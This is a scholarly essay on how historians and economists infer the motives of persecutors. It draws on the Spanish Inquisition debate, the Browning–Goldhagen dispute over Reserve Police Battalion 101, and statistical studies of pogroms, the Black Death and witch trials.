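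Skinner argued elsewhere that professed principles can shape conduct even when nobody sincerely holds them. People who justify themselves by appealing to a principle cannot break it too openly, or the justification will fail. A ruler who persecutes for power while claiming to save souls may therefore have to offer victims the chance to recant, just as a sincere ruler would, so the offer is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. Conduct that the public could not see, or that did not help the persecutor's reputation, is better evidence of motive.

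### Belief or power: Gregory and Moore

Historians disagree about how far to trust religious explanations. Brad Gregory's *Salvation at Stake* (1999) studies sixteenth-century Protestants, Anabaptists and Catholics who died for their faith, and the authorities who killed them. According to the review *Gregory, Salvation at Stake* (2003), he takes the religious motives of both very seriously. He draws on letters, songs, sermons and pamphlets to show that all three groups thought eternal life depended on holding the right doctrine. Secular authorities believed they had a duty to prosecute heresy, and killed those who persisted after vigorous efforts to win them back. The Christian Century's *Salvation at Stake, by Brad S. Gregory* describes his objection to postmodern theorists, who hold that both martyrs and persecutors mistook their own cultural constructions for truth.

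Marcia Colish, in her review of *Salvation at Stake*, calls the martyrs' willingness to die for their beliefs the litmus test. It is strong evidence about the martyrs, since many could have saved themselves by recanting, but much weaker evidence about their killers, who risked far less. The efforts to win prisoners back are better evidence about the killers, because a judge who only wanted a heretic dead had no need to argue with him. But these efforts are consistent with both a desire for religious unity and concern for the prisoner's soul. Proast pointed out that burnings tended to make spectators sympathize with the victims, so a ruler who cared only about control also had reason to prefer a recantation.

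In *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (1987), R. I. Moore argued that persecution became a habit in western Europe between about 950 and 1250, as governments grew stronger and employed more educated clerks. Heretics, Jews and lepers had little in common, yet the authorities came to describe and treat them in similar ways. Moore concluded that the explanation lay with the persecutors, and that persecution helped rulers and their officials extend their power. He did not think popular hatred drove it. Evidence that crowds usually led and officials reluctantly followed would count against him, as would a rise in persecution where government was weak. Statistical studies can test for such patterns across many places.

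Gregory and Moore could both be right, since they cover different centuries and answer somewhat different questions. Moore explains why institutions that persecuted people arose and spread, while Gregory explains why people thought it right to kill. An official might sincerely fear heresy and also owe his career to prosecuting it. To find out whether the fear or the career mattered more to him, we would need a case where the two would lead him to act differently, such as a heretic whose prosecution would damage his career.

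### The Spanish Inquisition

In 1391, anti-Jewish riots in Spain led many Jews to accept baptism. These converts and their descendants, known as conversos, could hold public offices that were closed to Jews, and many rose high in government and the Church. The Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1480, accused them of practising Judaism in secret. According to a review in The New York Review of Books (1996), conversos made up more than 95 per cent of the thousands of people it punished in its first twenty years. That figure doesn't show the inquisitors' motive, because conversos were both the obvious targets for anyone who hated people of Jewish descent and the people most likely to keep Jewish customs.

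| Explanation | Main evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquisitors wanted to suppress secret Judaism | Trial records in which the accused describe Jewish fasts, prayers and sabbaths | Private papers in which inquisitors admit that the charges are false |
| Heresy was a pretext for racial and political hostility | Rabbis' rulings that conversos were Christians, and rules against "impure" blood | Signs that the accusers feared heresy and accepted conversos who were orthodox |
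| The Inquisition was a way to take property | Confiscations, and suspicions at the time that inquisitors picked out the rich | Regular prosecution of the poor, at a loss |

The historians Henry Charles Lea and Yitzhak Baer relied heavily on the Inquisition's trial records, in which the accused repeatedly confessed to Jewish practices, usually without torture. Benzion Netanyahu, in *The Origins of the Inquisition in Fifteenth-Century Spain* (1995), refused to use these records because he believed the court fabricated evidence. He turned instead to the writings of rabbis, conversos and their opponents, and concluded that nearly all conversos were sincere Christians by the middle of the fifteenth century. According to Kirkus Reviews (1995), he argues that defending orthodoxy was only a pretext and that the real cause was a long build-up of racism.

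The London Review of Books pointed out that Netanyahu's own sources were partisan too. Prominent conversos wanted to clear their people of suspicion, and the rabbis had refused to become Christians. Commentary's *Old & New Christians* adds that the rabbis may have used a different standard from historians. If a converso passed up a chance to sail from Spain but attended a Passover meal the next day, a rabbi might call him a willing Christian, while a historian would count him as a secret Jew. An inquisitor would presumably have agreed with the historian, so the rabbis' rulings don't show that the Inquisition had no secret Jews to find.

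Netanyahu's argument from dates is stronger. He found no reliable evidence from before 1480 that secret Judaism was widespread enough to explain a special court, and he thought that persecution later drove some conversos back to Judaism. The New York Review of Books found this convincing. The London Review of Books accepted that knowledge of Judaism among conversos may have been declining by the middle of the fifteenth century, but stressed that the situation changed in 1492, when Ferdinand and Isabella expelled the Jews and many converted unwillingly to stay. Later trial records may therefore describe real secret Judaism without explaining why the monarchs founded the Inquisition.

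The charge of heresy may have been false in 1480 without being a pretext. Netanyahu briefly conceded that many people believed it, and Commentary argues that many inquisitors must have believed it too, at a time when most people trusted confessions obtained by torture. A persecutor can sincerely hold a false belief, which is also a problem for programs that learn values from historical records. To show that the charge was a pretext, we would need evidence that the inquisitors knew it was false or did not care whether the accused were guilty. They did not convict everyone, which suggests that some of them did care, though a court that wanted to look fair would also acquit people occasionally.

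The evidence for racial hostility is strongest in the south. In 1449, the city council of Toledo adopted a statute excluding people of Jewish descent from office, on the theory that their blood was impure. An Old Christian (someone with no Jewish ancestry) who cared only about heresy would have had no reason to exclude a devout converso. But The New York Review of Books found that for most of the century, perhaps a dozen towns and institutions at most adopted such rules, and that they became common only after the Inquisition began. There was little tension in northern cities such as Barcelona, where many conversos also held office. Racism may therefore explain what happened in Toledo but not the Inquisition, which covered the whole country.

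It also does little to explain the monarchs' conduct. Ferdinand and Isabella expelled the Jews but let the conversos stay, and according to the London Review of Books they hoped that most Jews would convert, which would have created more conversos. This is compatible with Netanyahu's view, because he did not think that Ferdinand hated conversos. He argued that the king founded the Inquisition to win the support of their enemies. Yet the great lords who rebelled against Ferdinand in Andalusia in 1507 and 1508 were Old Christians, and an official of converso origin helped him defeat his opponents in Catalonia in 1490. The New York Review of Books calls the theory possible but unproven. Ferdinand said publicly in 1507 that conversos had served him well, but a king who depended on their service would have said so whatever he thought of them.

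The argument from property is harder to test. Many contemporaries, including Isabella's secretary Hernando del Pulgar, suspected that inquisitors picked out the rich. Netanyahu denied that robbery was the Inquisition's main purpose, though he thought Ferdinand exploited it for money. The financial records have not survived, and recent studies suggest that the king received little from confiscated property. That doesn't rule out greed, because he may have expected more, or others may have kept the proceeds. A preference for rich victims wouldn't prove greed either, since the richest conversos were often the ones competing with Old Christians for office. As with the landless minority, prosecutions of people who had nothing to take would be better evidence of motive.

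The people behind the Inquisition may not all have shared a motive. In Netanyahu's account, the king used persecution for political gain, while many of the conversos' enemies acted out of hatred. He wrote that persecution went too far, so that "from a means it became an end". If that is right, we can infer little from Ferdinand's letters about why an inquisitor in Seville burned someone. Better evidence would be whether the inquisitor kept prosecuting conversos after the king had nothing left to gain.

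## One police battalion, two explanations

Netanyahu and his opponents disagreed partly because they trusted different sources. The historians Christopher Browning and Daniel Goldhagen read largely the same interrogations of German policemen but reached opposite conclusions about why the men killed. The policemen belonged to Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men that, according to The Holocaust Chronicle, was responsible for the deaths of 83,000 Jews in occupied Poland.

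Their testimony is detailed but late. Prosecutors in Hamburg began to investigate the battalion as a whole only in 1962 (US Holocaust Memorial Museum). They put fourteen men on trial in 1967, and five received prison terms. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) draws on the interrogations of 210 former members. Most of the rank and file were working-class men from Hamburg, with an average age of 39, whom the army considered too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. The men had grown up before the Nazis came to power and knew other moral standards.

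### The offer at Józefów

On 13 July 1942, the battalion drove to Józefów, a Polish village where about 1,800 Jews lived. It had orders to send the young men to a work camp and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and elderly people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept as he explained this to his men. He said that he disliked the orders too, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward too.

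More men got out of the shooting in other ways. A lieutenant had asked for a different assignment the day before. A sergeant released several men who approached him. Others lingered by the trucks, missed on purpose or stopped after a few shots. In his book *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning puts the share who did not become killers at perhaps 10 per cent and certainly no more than 20. The consequences of refusing were fairly mild. One man got extra guard duty and no promotion, but the lieutenant eventually went home to Hamburg and rose in rank.

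Trapp's offer comes close to testing one common excuse. Defendants in postwar trials said they had killed because disobedience meant a concentration camp or execution. Anyone who killed only for that reason should have accepted the offer, unless he thought himself too young to qualify or had not heard it, as many of the men later claimed. Browning and Goldhagen both reject the excuse, and neither knows of a German who suffered serious punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. But the offer doesn't distinguish a man who wanted Jews dead from one who dreaded his comrades' contempt, because the men had to accept it in front of one another.

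### Conformity or conviction

Browning gives great weight to that dread. The battalion had to carry out the massacre whether or not any one man took part, so a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. He also seemed to reproach them, and he risked isolation in a country where he had nobody else to turn to. Most of those who refused said they were too weak to kill, not too good, and so did not challenge the others' standards. If Browning is right, the typical policeman shot people to keep his place in the unit, and any hostility in the act was instrumental.

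Other motives supported this one. Trapp was a weak authority, but he invoked orders from the highest level. Two men who refused explained that they had businesses or trades at home and did not need a police career. A captain hid his severe stomach cramps from his superiors to keep his command. Those who shot all day at Józefów found later killings easier. Browning also thinks years of antisemitic propaganda made it easier for the men to exclude Jews from the people they felt any obligation to, but he doubts the propaganda was enough to turn them into killers.

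Goldhagen (1996), in *A reply to my critics*, thinks that the killers were convinced before they killed. He argues that most Germans believed Jews were a powerful enemy whose evil was racial and could not change. In his view, the killers therefore thought that exterminating Jews was "necessary and just", and few took Trapp's offer because few objected. At a symposium with Browning, whose main speeches appear in Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier's *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (1996), Goldhagen quoted a member of the battalion who said that so many men volunteered for firing squads that officers had to leave some behind. This is better evidence of willingness than declining Trapp's offer, since a man who only wanted to avoid attention could have let others volunteer. It is weaker evidence about later shootings, by which time the men may have grown used to killing.

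Goldhagen also argues that if most of the men had disapproved of the massacre, pressure from comrades would have discouraged it. Browning replies that the men were probably thinking more about themselves than about the victims. One policeman, asked why he had not accepted the offer, said he thought he could master the situation and that the Jews would not escape even without him. Men who privately disapproved may also have assumed that everyone else approved. Goldhagen is right that conformity is an incomplete explanation, because someone has to make killing the norm. In this case, it could have been the regime and a minority of enthusiasts.

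### What the cruelty shows

Goldhagen argues that historians have to explain more than the killing. Guards and policemen also beat and humiliated Jews when it served no purpose, and they took photographs as souvenirs. His most telling example is a march of women prisoners from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, an adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

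Guards who were only obeying orders would have stopped, and if the war had made them brutal towards everyone, they would have attacked both groups, assuming that the two marched in similar conditions. The killings are therefore strong evidence of hostility towards Jews in particular, and are harder to explain by conformity than the shooting at Józefów. But this evidence is about these guards, who did not belong to Battalion 101, and a Jewish witness recalled that some of the older ones were mostly good-natured.

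Browning answered that cruelty accompanies state-sponsored killing almost everywhere. He mentioned the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the Croatian Ustasha, who killed Serbs as well as Jews. This weakens the case for a uniquely German cause, but the killers may still have wanted their victims to suffer, because the situation may have created that wish. Browning describes a lieutenant who once hurried his men away from Minsk to avoid taking part in a killing and later came to enjoy killing. For that man, harm may have begun as a means and become an end, as Netanyahu thought had happened in the Inquisition.

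Conviction isn't the same as terminal hostility either. A man who thinks a massacre is necessary for his country's safety wants it as a means, and one who thinks the victims deserve it may want to punish them for crimes he imagines they committed. One policeman Goldhagen quotes believed that Jews had caused Germany's decline after the First World War. Another said that his colleagues enjoyed the shootings and that their motive was revenge. Goldhagen's evidence covers fear, retribution and delight in suffering. He doesn't need to separate them, because any of the three would refute the claim that the killers were reluctant.

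### Testimony from men with something to hide

Former policemen under investigation had strong reason to say that they had killed reluctantly. Goldhagen therefore excluded self-exculpatory statements that no other evidence corroborated. He wrote that accepting them would be like writing a history of crime from what criminals tell the police. Browning objected that this rule leaves mostly admissions of eagerness, and so guarantees a picture of eager killers. He cited a man who told investigators in 1964 that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later the man came back uninvited, saying that he wanted to unburden his conscience. He said that he had shot people at Józefów, deliberately missed the fourth, and then run into the woods and vomited.

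Both historians have a point. If guilty and reluctant men would both claim reluctance, we learn little about a man from that claim. But if we leave out such claims and generalize from the remaining statements, we treat the most candid or boastful men as typical. Details a liar would have no reason to invent, such as the earlier shots this man admitted, deserve more weight than a bare denial.

Witnesses with no motive to protect the killers would help. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. He recalled that three of its thirteen policemen never joined operations against Jews and that nobody seemed to mind. The second in command was a sadist, but Rufeisen had the impression that the men saw killing Jews as dirty work, unlike fighting partisans. His account supports Browning, though it covers only one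 small post. Goldhagen says that many survivors remember killers full of hatred, and he criticizes historians for ignoring these survivors.

Antisemitism hardly came up in the interrogators' questions or the men's answers. In 1991 Browning declined to draw any conclusion from this, since the subject might have been irrelevant to the men or too painful for them to face.

### Killers who were not German

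Browning was willing to argue from silence in another case. Fourteen young men from Luxembourg, which Germany had annexed, served in the battalion. If they killed as readily as the Germans, a peculiarly German hatred cannot have been essential. One German witness said that the Luxembourgers were present at every action of their company after Józefów. Two of them later published accounts of their service that described faking machine-gun stoppages and passing information to the Polish resistance but never mentioned Jews. Browning reasoned that men so keen to record their dissent would have mentioned any refusal to shoot Jews.

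The inference is sounder than one from the Germans' silence about antisemitism, because the Germans had a reason to keep quiet, while the Luxembourgers had a reason to speak. But it still rests on three people's accounts. Goldhagen replies to such comparisons that antisemitism was common elsewhere in Europe, and that this is why Germany found so many helpers. To answer him, we would need evidence about what the Luxembourgers thought of Jews as well as what they did.

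The battalion also killed Poles who weren't Jewish. In January 1943, some of its men were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, found almost only elderly people there, shot twelve to fifteen of them, mostly women, and then went to the cinema. The men evidently didn't need to hate Jews to kill defenceless people, though some may still have hated Jews.

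*The Controversy that Isn't* (Rosenfeld, 1999) reports that scholars almost unanimously criticized Goldhagen. Much of the criticism concerned his claim that most Germans shared the killers' beliefs. He answered that his conclusions about the killers could stand even if he was wrong about other Germans. That is true of the guards at Helmbrechts but less true of the men at Józefów, because their conduct alone fits both explanations, and Goldhagen relies on his claim about Germans in general to choose between them.

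### Did the regime kill at a loss?

Battalion 101 did not decide to exterminate Europe's Jews, and we may learn little from its members' motives about those of the men who did. In the middle of a war it was in danger of losing, Germany used men and trains, and gave up potential workers, to kill people who posed no threat to it. One argument is that if the killing brought no benefit, the leaders must have valued it for its own sake. Goldhagen similarly stresses how many resources the state devoted to killing people with whom it had no real conflict.

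Browning found, however, that the regime diverted almost no real military resources to clearing the Polish ghettos. It relied on overage reservists and on Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. The history blog Holocaust Controversies (2011) also notes that the Nazis spared a minority of Jews for forced labour, as they did at Józefów, but that this minority kept shrinking.

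Some historians argue that the killing was profitable. Götz Aly's *Hitler's Beneficiaries* traces how officials moved stolen Jewish wealth into the state budget, where it helped fund benefits for ordinary Germans. The London Review of Books' *It Never Occurred to Them* reports his estimate that plunder covered 75 per cent of the budget, and the historian Adam Tooze's reply that the true figure was about a quarter. A review published by Ramapo College says expropriations never exceeded 5 per cent. These figures may not count the same things, since Germany also plundered the countries it occupied. A state can rob people without killing them, so plunder explains the confiscations better than the murders. Aly also has to explain why officials chose to rob Jews, and he discusses antisemitism on only ten of his book's more than four hundred pages.

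Food shortages give a stronger reason for killing, because killing people leaves fewer to feed. Gerlach (2016), in *Hunger policies and mass murder*, describes how the British blockade cut off imports that Germany depended on. German leaders believed that hunger had helped cause the collapse of 1918, and they were determined to prevent another. According to the London Review of Books' summary of Gerlach's account, officials marked millions of people in the east for starvation when supplies fell short, and killed Jews first as "surplus eaters". This fits the order at Józefów to spare those who could work. Tooze, in *Chartbook 453*, adds that the planners meant to starve the whole urban population of the western Soviet Union, most of whom were not Jewish.

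Scarcity explains why officials wanted fewer people to feed, but not why they targeted Jews first. They may have hated Jews, or they may simply have been indifferent to whether Jews lived. Different officials may also have had different reasons. *Dying Hungry* (2021) describes Nazi pragmatists and fanatics who reached agreement on food policy towards Jews from different starting points.

Security raises the same difficulty. In Serbia in 1941, the German army wanted hostages to shoot in reprisal for partisan attacks but feared alienating the Serbs, so it rounded up and shot Jews. The reprisals served a military purpose, but the army chose victims whose lives it considered expendable. At Józefów, two witnesses remembered Trapp saying that the village's Jews had supported the partisans. Yet Browning found no major overlap between killing suspected partisans and killing Jews in the battalion's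 area in 1942, so Trapp's claim looks more like an excuse than a reason.

### Paying to remove an imaginary threat

Germany's leaders may have expected the killing to benefit Germany even if it did not. Suppose a ruler gives a minority's ruin no value in itself, and killing them would require him to give up something he values at 6 units. He believes that if they live, there is a one-in-ten chance they will cause a defeat, which he values at −100. Killing them would then avert an expected loss of 10, so he expects a net gain of 4. An observer who knows the minority is harmless sees him give up 6 units for no benefit. If she assumes the ruler also knows this, she will conclude that he values their ruin at more than 6.

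Requiring a larger sacrifice doesn't solve the problem. The ruler would go on killing at any sacrifice below 10, so how much he would sacrifice measures his fear just as it would measure another ruler's malice. We need independent evidence of what he believed.

Plenty of evidence shows that leading Nazis professed such beliefs. In his testament, Hitler blamed Jews for the starvation of "Aryan" children because he thought they had inspired the blockade. Tooze describes the destruction of the Jewish population as a first step towards rooting out the Bolshevik state. Otto Ohlendorf, whose unit murdered tens of thousands of Jews in the Soviet Union, asked his wife in a letter smuggled out of prison what else they could have done when they faced "demons at work". Goldhagen is right that the enemy was imaginary, but people who believe in an imaginary enemy can still have that belief as their reason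 to kill.

These beliefs may have come from hatred, since people readily believe the worst of those they already hate. Their effects were also unusually hard to distinguish from those of malice. Aquinas's Church offered a first-time heretic his life if he recanted, but someone who believes that a danger is hereditary has no reason to make such an offer, and may fear even infants. So he will act like a malicious man in many of the situations that would normally show the difference between them. Cruelty that makes no one safer is still some evidence of malice, though a wish for revenge could also explain it.

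Losing the belief would be a better test, because hostility based only on fear should disappear when the belief does. Goldhagen quotes one killer who said after the war that he had suddenly seen that Jews were not enemies of his people and that "It was all a base lie". If he meant it, he had probably killed because of what he believed. But Germany had lost by then, and he had good reason to say this whether or not he meant it.

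## When persecution rises and falls: statistical studies of history

Browning and Goldhagen argued over the testimony of a few hundred men. Economists have instead counted attacks across hundreds of towns to find out what made them more or less common. If people persecute a minority for gain, persecution should be more common when there is more to gain. The amount to be gained should matter less if they value the harm itself.

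A ruler's expected losses from persecution should affect the decision to persecute, whether the motive is greed or malice. Suppose that a ruler who attacked a minority would lose 5 units through lower tax revenue and civil disorder. A greedy ruler values the minority's goods at 2 units, and a malicious ruler values the minority's ruin at 2, so either would end up 3 units worse off by attacking. Under softmax choice with β = 1, each would still attack about 5 per cent of the time.

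| Situation | Greedy ruler attacks | Malicious ruler attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 5% | 5% |
| The cost of attacking falls from 5 to 4 | 12% | 12% |
| The minority's goods become worth 1 unit more | 12% | 5% |
| The minority has no goods | Under 1% | 5% |

When attacking becomes easier or less risky, the two rulers respond in the same way. To tell them apart, we need a case where the spoils change but the difficulty and risk of attacking don't, and such cases are rare. A failed harvest makes a neighbour's money more tempting, but it may also start riots that the authorities can't contain. Those riots give anyone who already wanted to hurt the minority, for whatever reason, an opportunity to do so. An increase in attacks after a failed harvest could therefore come from this opportunity rather than a new motive.

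### Cold summers and weak states

In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama asked whether bad harvests led to attacks on Jews. They used the *Encyclopaedia Judaica* to identify 821 expulsions and 545 pogroms (violent attacks on a Jewish community) in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They matched these to summer temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, pollen and old documents. Then they tested whether a city was more likely to persecute its Jews after a cold five-year period, comparing each city with itself at other times and with other cities at the same time.

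In a typical five-year period, a city with a Jewish community had about a 2 per cent chance of a persecution. If the previous five years had been a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance rose by about one percentage point. Temperatures in later years didn't predict persecutions in earlier ones, which gives some support to the idea that the cold was the cause. But the effect depends heavily on Spain and Portugal, and falls to about half a point without the national expulsions of 1492 and 1497. When Anderson and colleagues used yearly data and allowed for differences between cities and between years, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. Even if we accept the larger figure, about two thirds of the persecutions that followed a cold spell would have happened anyway.

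In their explanation, many kings had a good reason to keep Jews in their kingdoms in ordinary years, because they let Jews lend money at interest and taxed the profits. Hunger made the population restless, and a weak king might be unable to protect the Jews from a mob, or might take their money before the mob did. In 1315, France readmitted Jews on condition that they lend money and serve the crown's finances. The harvests then failed repeatedly. In 1320, a popular movement called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles in the north, then marched south and attacked Jews in one town after another. The king protected Jews where he could, and the massacres happened where his authority was weak.

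The statistics fit this story. In regions with a below-average record of stable self-government, a one-degree drop in temperature raised the chance of persecution by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 elsewhere. This is evidence that opportunity mattered, but it reveals little about the attackers' motives. Contemporaries reported that people who owed money to Jews had stirred up the Shepherds. Some who joined may have wanted to escape their debts, some may have wanted loot, and others may have hated Jews. If hunger and disorder drew in looters as well as people who hated Jews, attacks would increase in cold years even if hatred had started them.

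After about 1600, cold weather no longer led to more persecution, and persecution became rarer. In Germany, the number of attacks for each year that a city had a Jewish community fell by about 85 per cent. Yet Anderson and colleagues found little sign that people disliked Jews any less. Woodcuts degrading Jews remained common in Germany until 1800, and French writers of the seventeenth century produced many antisemitic treatises. Wheat prices became less sensitive to the weather, but Anderson and colleagues doubt that better markets explain the whole decline. They also credit stronger states, whose rulers could ignore popular hostility and sometimes had reason to. Cardinal Richelieu, for example, protected Portuguese Jews living in France as Christians because he valued them as merchants and financiers.

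If this is right, someone who judged hostility by the number of attacks would wrongly conclude that it had almost disappeared. Anderson and colleagues try to explain why bad harvests led to expulsions in some places and not in others, but they do not offer an economic explanation of antisemitism itself.

### The plague and the value of a moneylender

The Black Death killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. As the plague spread, so did a rumour that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells, and the authorities tortured Jews into confessing. In *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (2019), Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama studied the 124 western European towns that had a Jewish community in 1347 and for which they had a mortality estimate. About half of these towns attacked or expelled their Jews.

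Towns where a larger share of people died were less likely to persecute their Jews. Each additional percentage point of mortality reduced the chance of a persecution by about 0.9 points. A town that lost a fifth of its people had about a 65 per cent chance of persecuting its Jews, while one that lost three fifths had about a 29 per cent chance. When Jedwab and colleagues controlled for all 27 of their other variables, such as location, trade routes and type of government, the effect fell to 0.5 points and was only marginally distinguishable from chance.

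Before 1347, the towns that the plague would later hit hardest were no more or less likely to persecute Jews than other towns, which suggests that mortality wasn't a proxy for some other difference between them. Jedwab and colleagues also used the fact that the plague entered Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina and was deadliest early on. Towns that were well connected to Messina, and towns that caught the plague early, lost more people for reasons that probably had nothing to do with their attitude to Jews. When the researchers used only the differences in mortality that came from these two factors, the estimated effect of mortality on persecution was larger.

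They explain it as a balance between two forces. The more people died, the more the survivors had to blame on the Jews. But trade and credit were also collapsing, so the survivors needed Jewish lenders and merchants more. High mortality protected Jews more in towns where they lent money or served traders, and less in towns near places where people had accused Jews of poisoning wells or murdering Christian children.

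The finding about lenders and traders is good evidence that people weighed the consequences of persecution, but it does little to show that they lacked terminal hostility. Townspeople who hated Jews might still have spared them if they needed credit, just as the malicious ruler holds back when attacking would harm his own interests. Towns that persecuted their Jews during the plague grew more slowly over the following centuries, but this is weak evidence of malice because the persecutors may not have foreseen the loss.

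Another finding is harder to explain by self-interest. High mortality protected Jews less in towns that the plague first reached at Christmastide or Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. It protected them more in towns first reached during Advent or Lent, the seasons of penance. The church calendar doesn't affect what a moneylender's goods are worth or how much a town needs credit, so the pattern suggests that religious feeling mattered. But festivals also bring crowds together, which makes riots easier to start, and people who blamed Jews for Jesus's death may have wanted retribution.

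The economic explanation also has rivals. In a 2017 working paper, Jedwab and colleagues set out a model in which people can get satisfaction from persecuting Jews even when they don't profit from it, especially if they blame Jews for the plague. The paper gives two other reasons why high mortality might have protected Jews. Survivors who saw Jews dying too may have stopped believing the rumour and so lost a motive to attack. In Marseille, for example, the plague killed about 50 per cent of the Jews and 55 per cent of the city's whole population. Alternatively, so many people may have died that the survivors could not organize an attack. The finding about lenders favours the economic explanation, but all three explanations could be true at once.

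### Competitors and creditors

The Reformation reduced some towns' need for Jewish lenders. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, which gave Jews an advantage in moneylending that they lost in regions that became Protestant. In *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, Becker and Pascali (2019) compared Protestant and Catholic areas of Germany before and after the Reformation, using data on more than a thousand cities over 600 years. After the Reformation, persecutions and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. This shift was larger in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders.

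Protestants might have turned on Jews for religious reasons. Martin Luther wrote a book against Jews in 1543 and urged rulers to expel them. Comparing cities helps test this explanation, because Protestants everywhere could read Luther, but only some lived in towns where Jews were established lenders. But Luther also attacked Jews for lending at interest, and that message may have appealed most to people who owed them money.

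Competition could have encouraged persecution in two ways. A Christian lender would gain customers if his Jewish rivals had to leave, which would make his hostility instrumental. The town could also replace the Jewish lenders it expelled, so everyone there, including people who hated Jews for other reasons, would lose less by persecuting them. Jedwab and colleagues describe Becker and Pascali's result in the second way, as a fall in the cost of antisemitism. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know who campaigned for the expulsions. If Christian lenders led the campaigns and other townspeople were indifferent, that would point to greed. The increase in anti-Jewish publications fits both accounts, since people may have written the tracts out of hatred or to justify getting rid of a competitor.

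*Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studied pogroms between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which the Russian Empire confined most of its Jews. Pogroms broke out when an economic shock coincided with political turmoil, mainly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. An earlier draft of the paper reported that crop failures in politically stable times did not cause pogroms.

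They explain this by the relationship between lender and borrower. In stable times, a lender would postpone or forgive the debt of a borrower who had lost his crop, because both expected to do business again. During political turmoil, borrowers could not credibly promise to pay later, so lenders demanded their money at once and violence followed.

Grosfeld and colleagues consider their evidence inconsistent with scapegoating, the theory that people blamed Jews for every misfortune. If that theory were the whole explanation, a failed harvest should have been enough to start a pogrom, and a Jewish grain trader should have been in no more danger than a Jewish tailor. Opportunity alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because if turmoil weakened the police, it would have made Jews easier to attack whatever work they did.

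This is some of the better evidence for a grievance with a practical basis. But a borrower who attacks his lender may want to cancel the debt, or he may be furious and want the lender to suffer. A crowd that burned the account books and went home would suggest the first motive, while one that went on to beat people who had never lent money would suggest the second. The pogroms also took place amid "widespread antisemitism", according to a summary of the research on the economics website VoxEU, so the study explains when and where people who were already hostile became violent.

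Moneylending seems to have protected Jews in 1348 but endangered them in Russia. Both findings make sense if people protect a lender when they expect to need him again and attack him when they don't. But the plague surely made the future uncertain too, so by this reasoning lenders should have called in their debts then as well. Until someone can predict when lending will protect a minority, we should be cautious about treating both results as confirming that persecution follows economic interest.

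### Witch trials as advertising

Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, defend a theory in which persecution is almost purely a means to an end. Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for followers, and most ordinary people believed in and feared witches. On this theory, a church tried witches to win over the public by showing that it could protect them from the Devil. Most of the accused belonged to the same faith as their prosecutors, so the trials were usually not a way of eliminating religious rivals.

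Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 European countries between 1300 and 1850. They had no consistent figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they measured competition between the two by counting battles in religious wars, and found 424. Between 1500 and 1699, each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people tried. When they compared each country only with itself and allowed for changes across Europe, the figure was about 3 per cent. Battles in the two decades after the trials had no clear association with them, as we would expect if competition led to trials and not the reverse.

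Battles are a doubtful measure of competition for followers. They also bring hunger, disorder and religious fervour, any of which could lead to more trials. The totals for some countries fit the theory badly. England had 65 battles and about 1,200 people on trial, while Switzerland had 4 battles and nearly 9,800. Comparing each country with itself over time avoids that problem, but the timing also fits poorly. Religious battles became less common between about 1585 and 1615, while witch trials peaked around 1590 and 1610. Leeson and Russ describe those years as a kind of cold war, with each side building alliances. That is reasonable, but it means their measure missed competition in some of the decades when trials were most common.

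Individual cases give the theory some support. At Christmas 1628, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches, because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were already doing so. The count agreed. He may have worried that his subjects would shift their loyalty to Catholicism, but the petitioners presumably wanted protection from witches. Competition may therefore explain why officials held trials, but not why people wanted them. Popular hostility to witches was older than the Reformation, since Pope Alexander IV had to restrain their prosecution in 1258, but the officials' incentive to act on it had changed.

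The study also retests the economist Emily Oster's 2004 finding that colder weather went with more witch trials, which Anderson and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own work. Leeson and Russ used Oster's weather data for the same countries and years, but with a larger collection of trials. They could not distinguish the effect of weather from chance, even when they added Germany, where nearly 40 per cent of the accused stood trial. Colder decades still had somewhat more trials. Leeson and Russ accept that historical weather data are poor and that their method may have removed much of the variation.

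Their result doesn't refute the finding about Jews, which concerns different victims and compares cities instead of whole countries. But it shows how much these results can depend on which records survive and how researchers group them. The studies of cold summers and the Black Death are also not fully independent, because they share two authors and both rely on encyclopedia entries about Jewish communities, some of which are much more detailed than others.

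### Hostility that outlasts its use

*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that German towns that attacked Jews in the Middle Ages were more likely to do so again six centuries later, in a completely different economy. This persistence would not be expected if persecution depended only on what people gained from it at the time. Pogroms during the plague, which the study used as an indicator of medieval antisemitism, predicted where the Nazi Party would do better in elections and where people would attack Jews in the 1920s. They also predicted where more people would write to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* and, once the Nazis were in power, where synagogues and Jewish residents would fare worse. Differences in political extremism or in general attitudes to violence did not explain the result.

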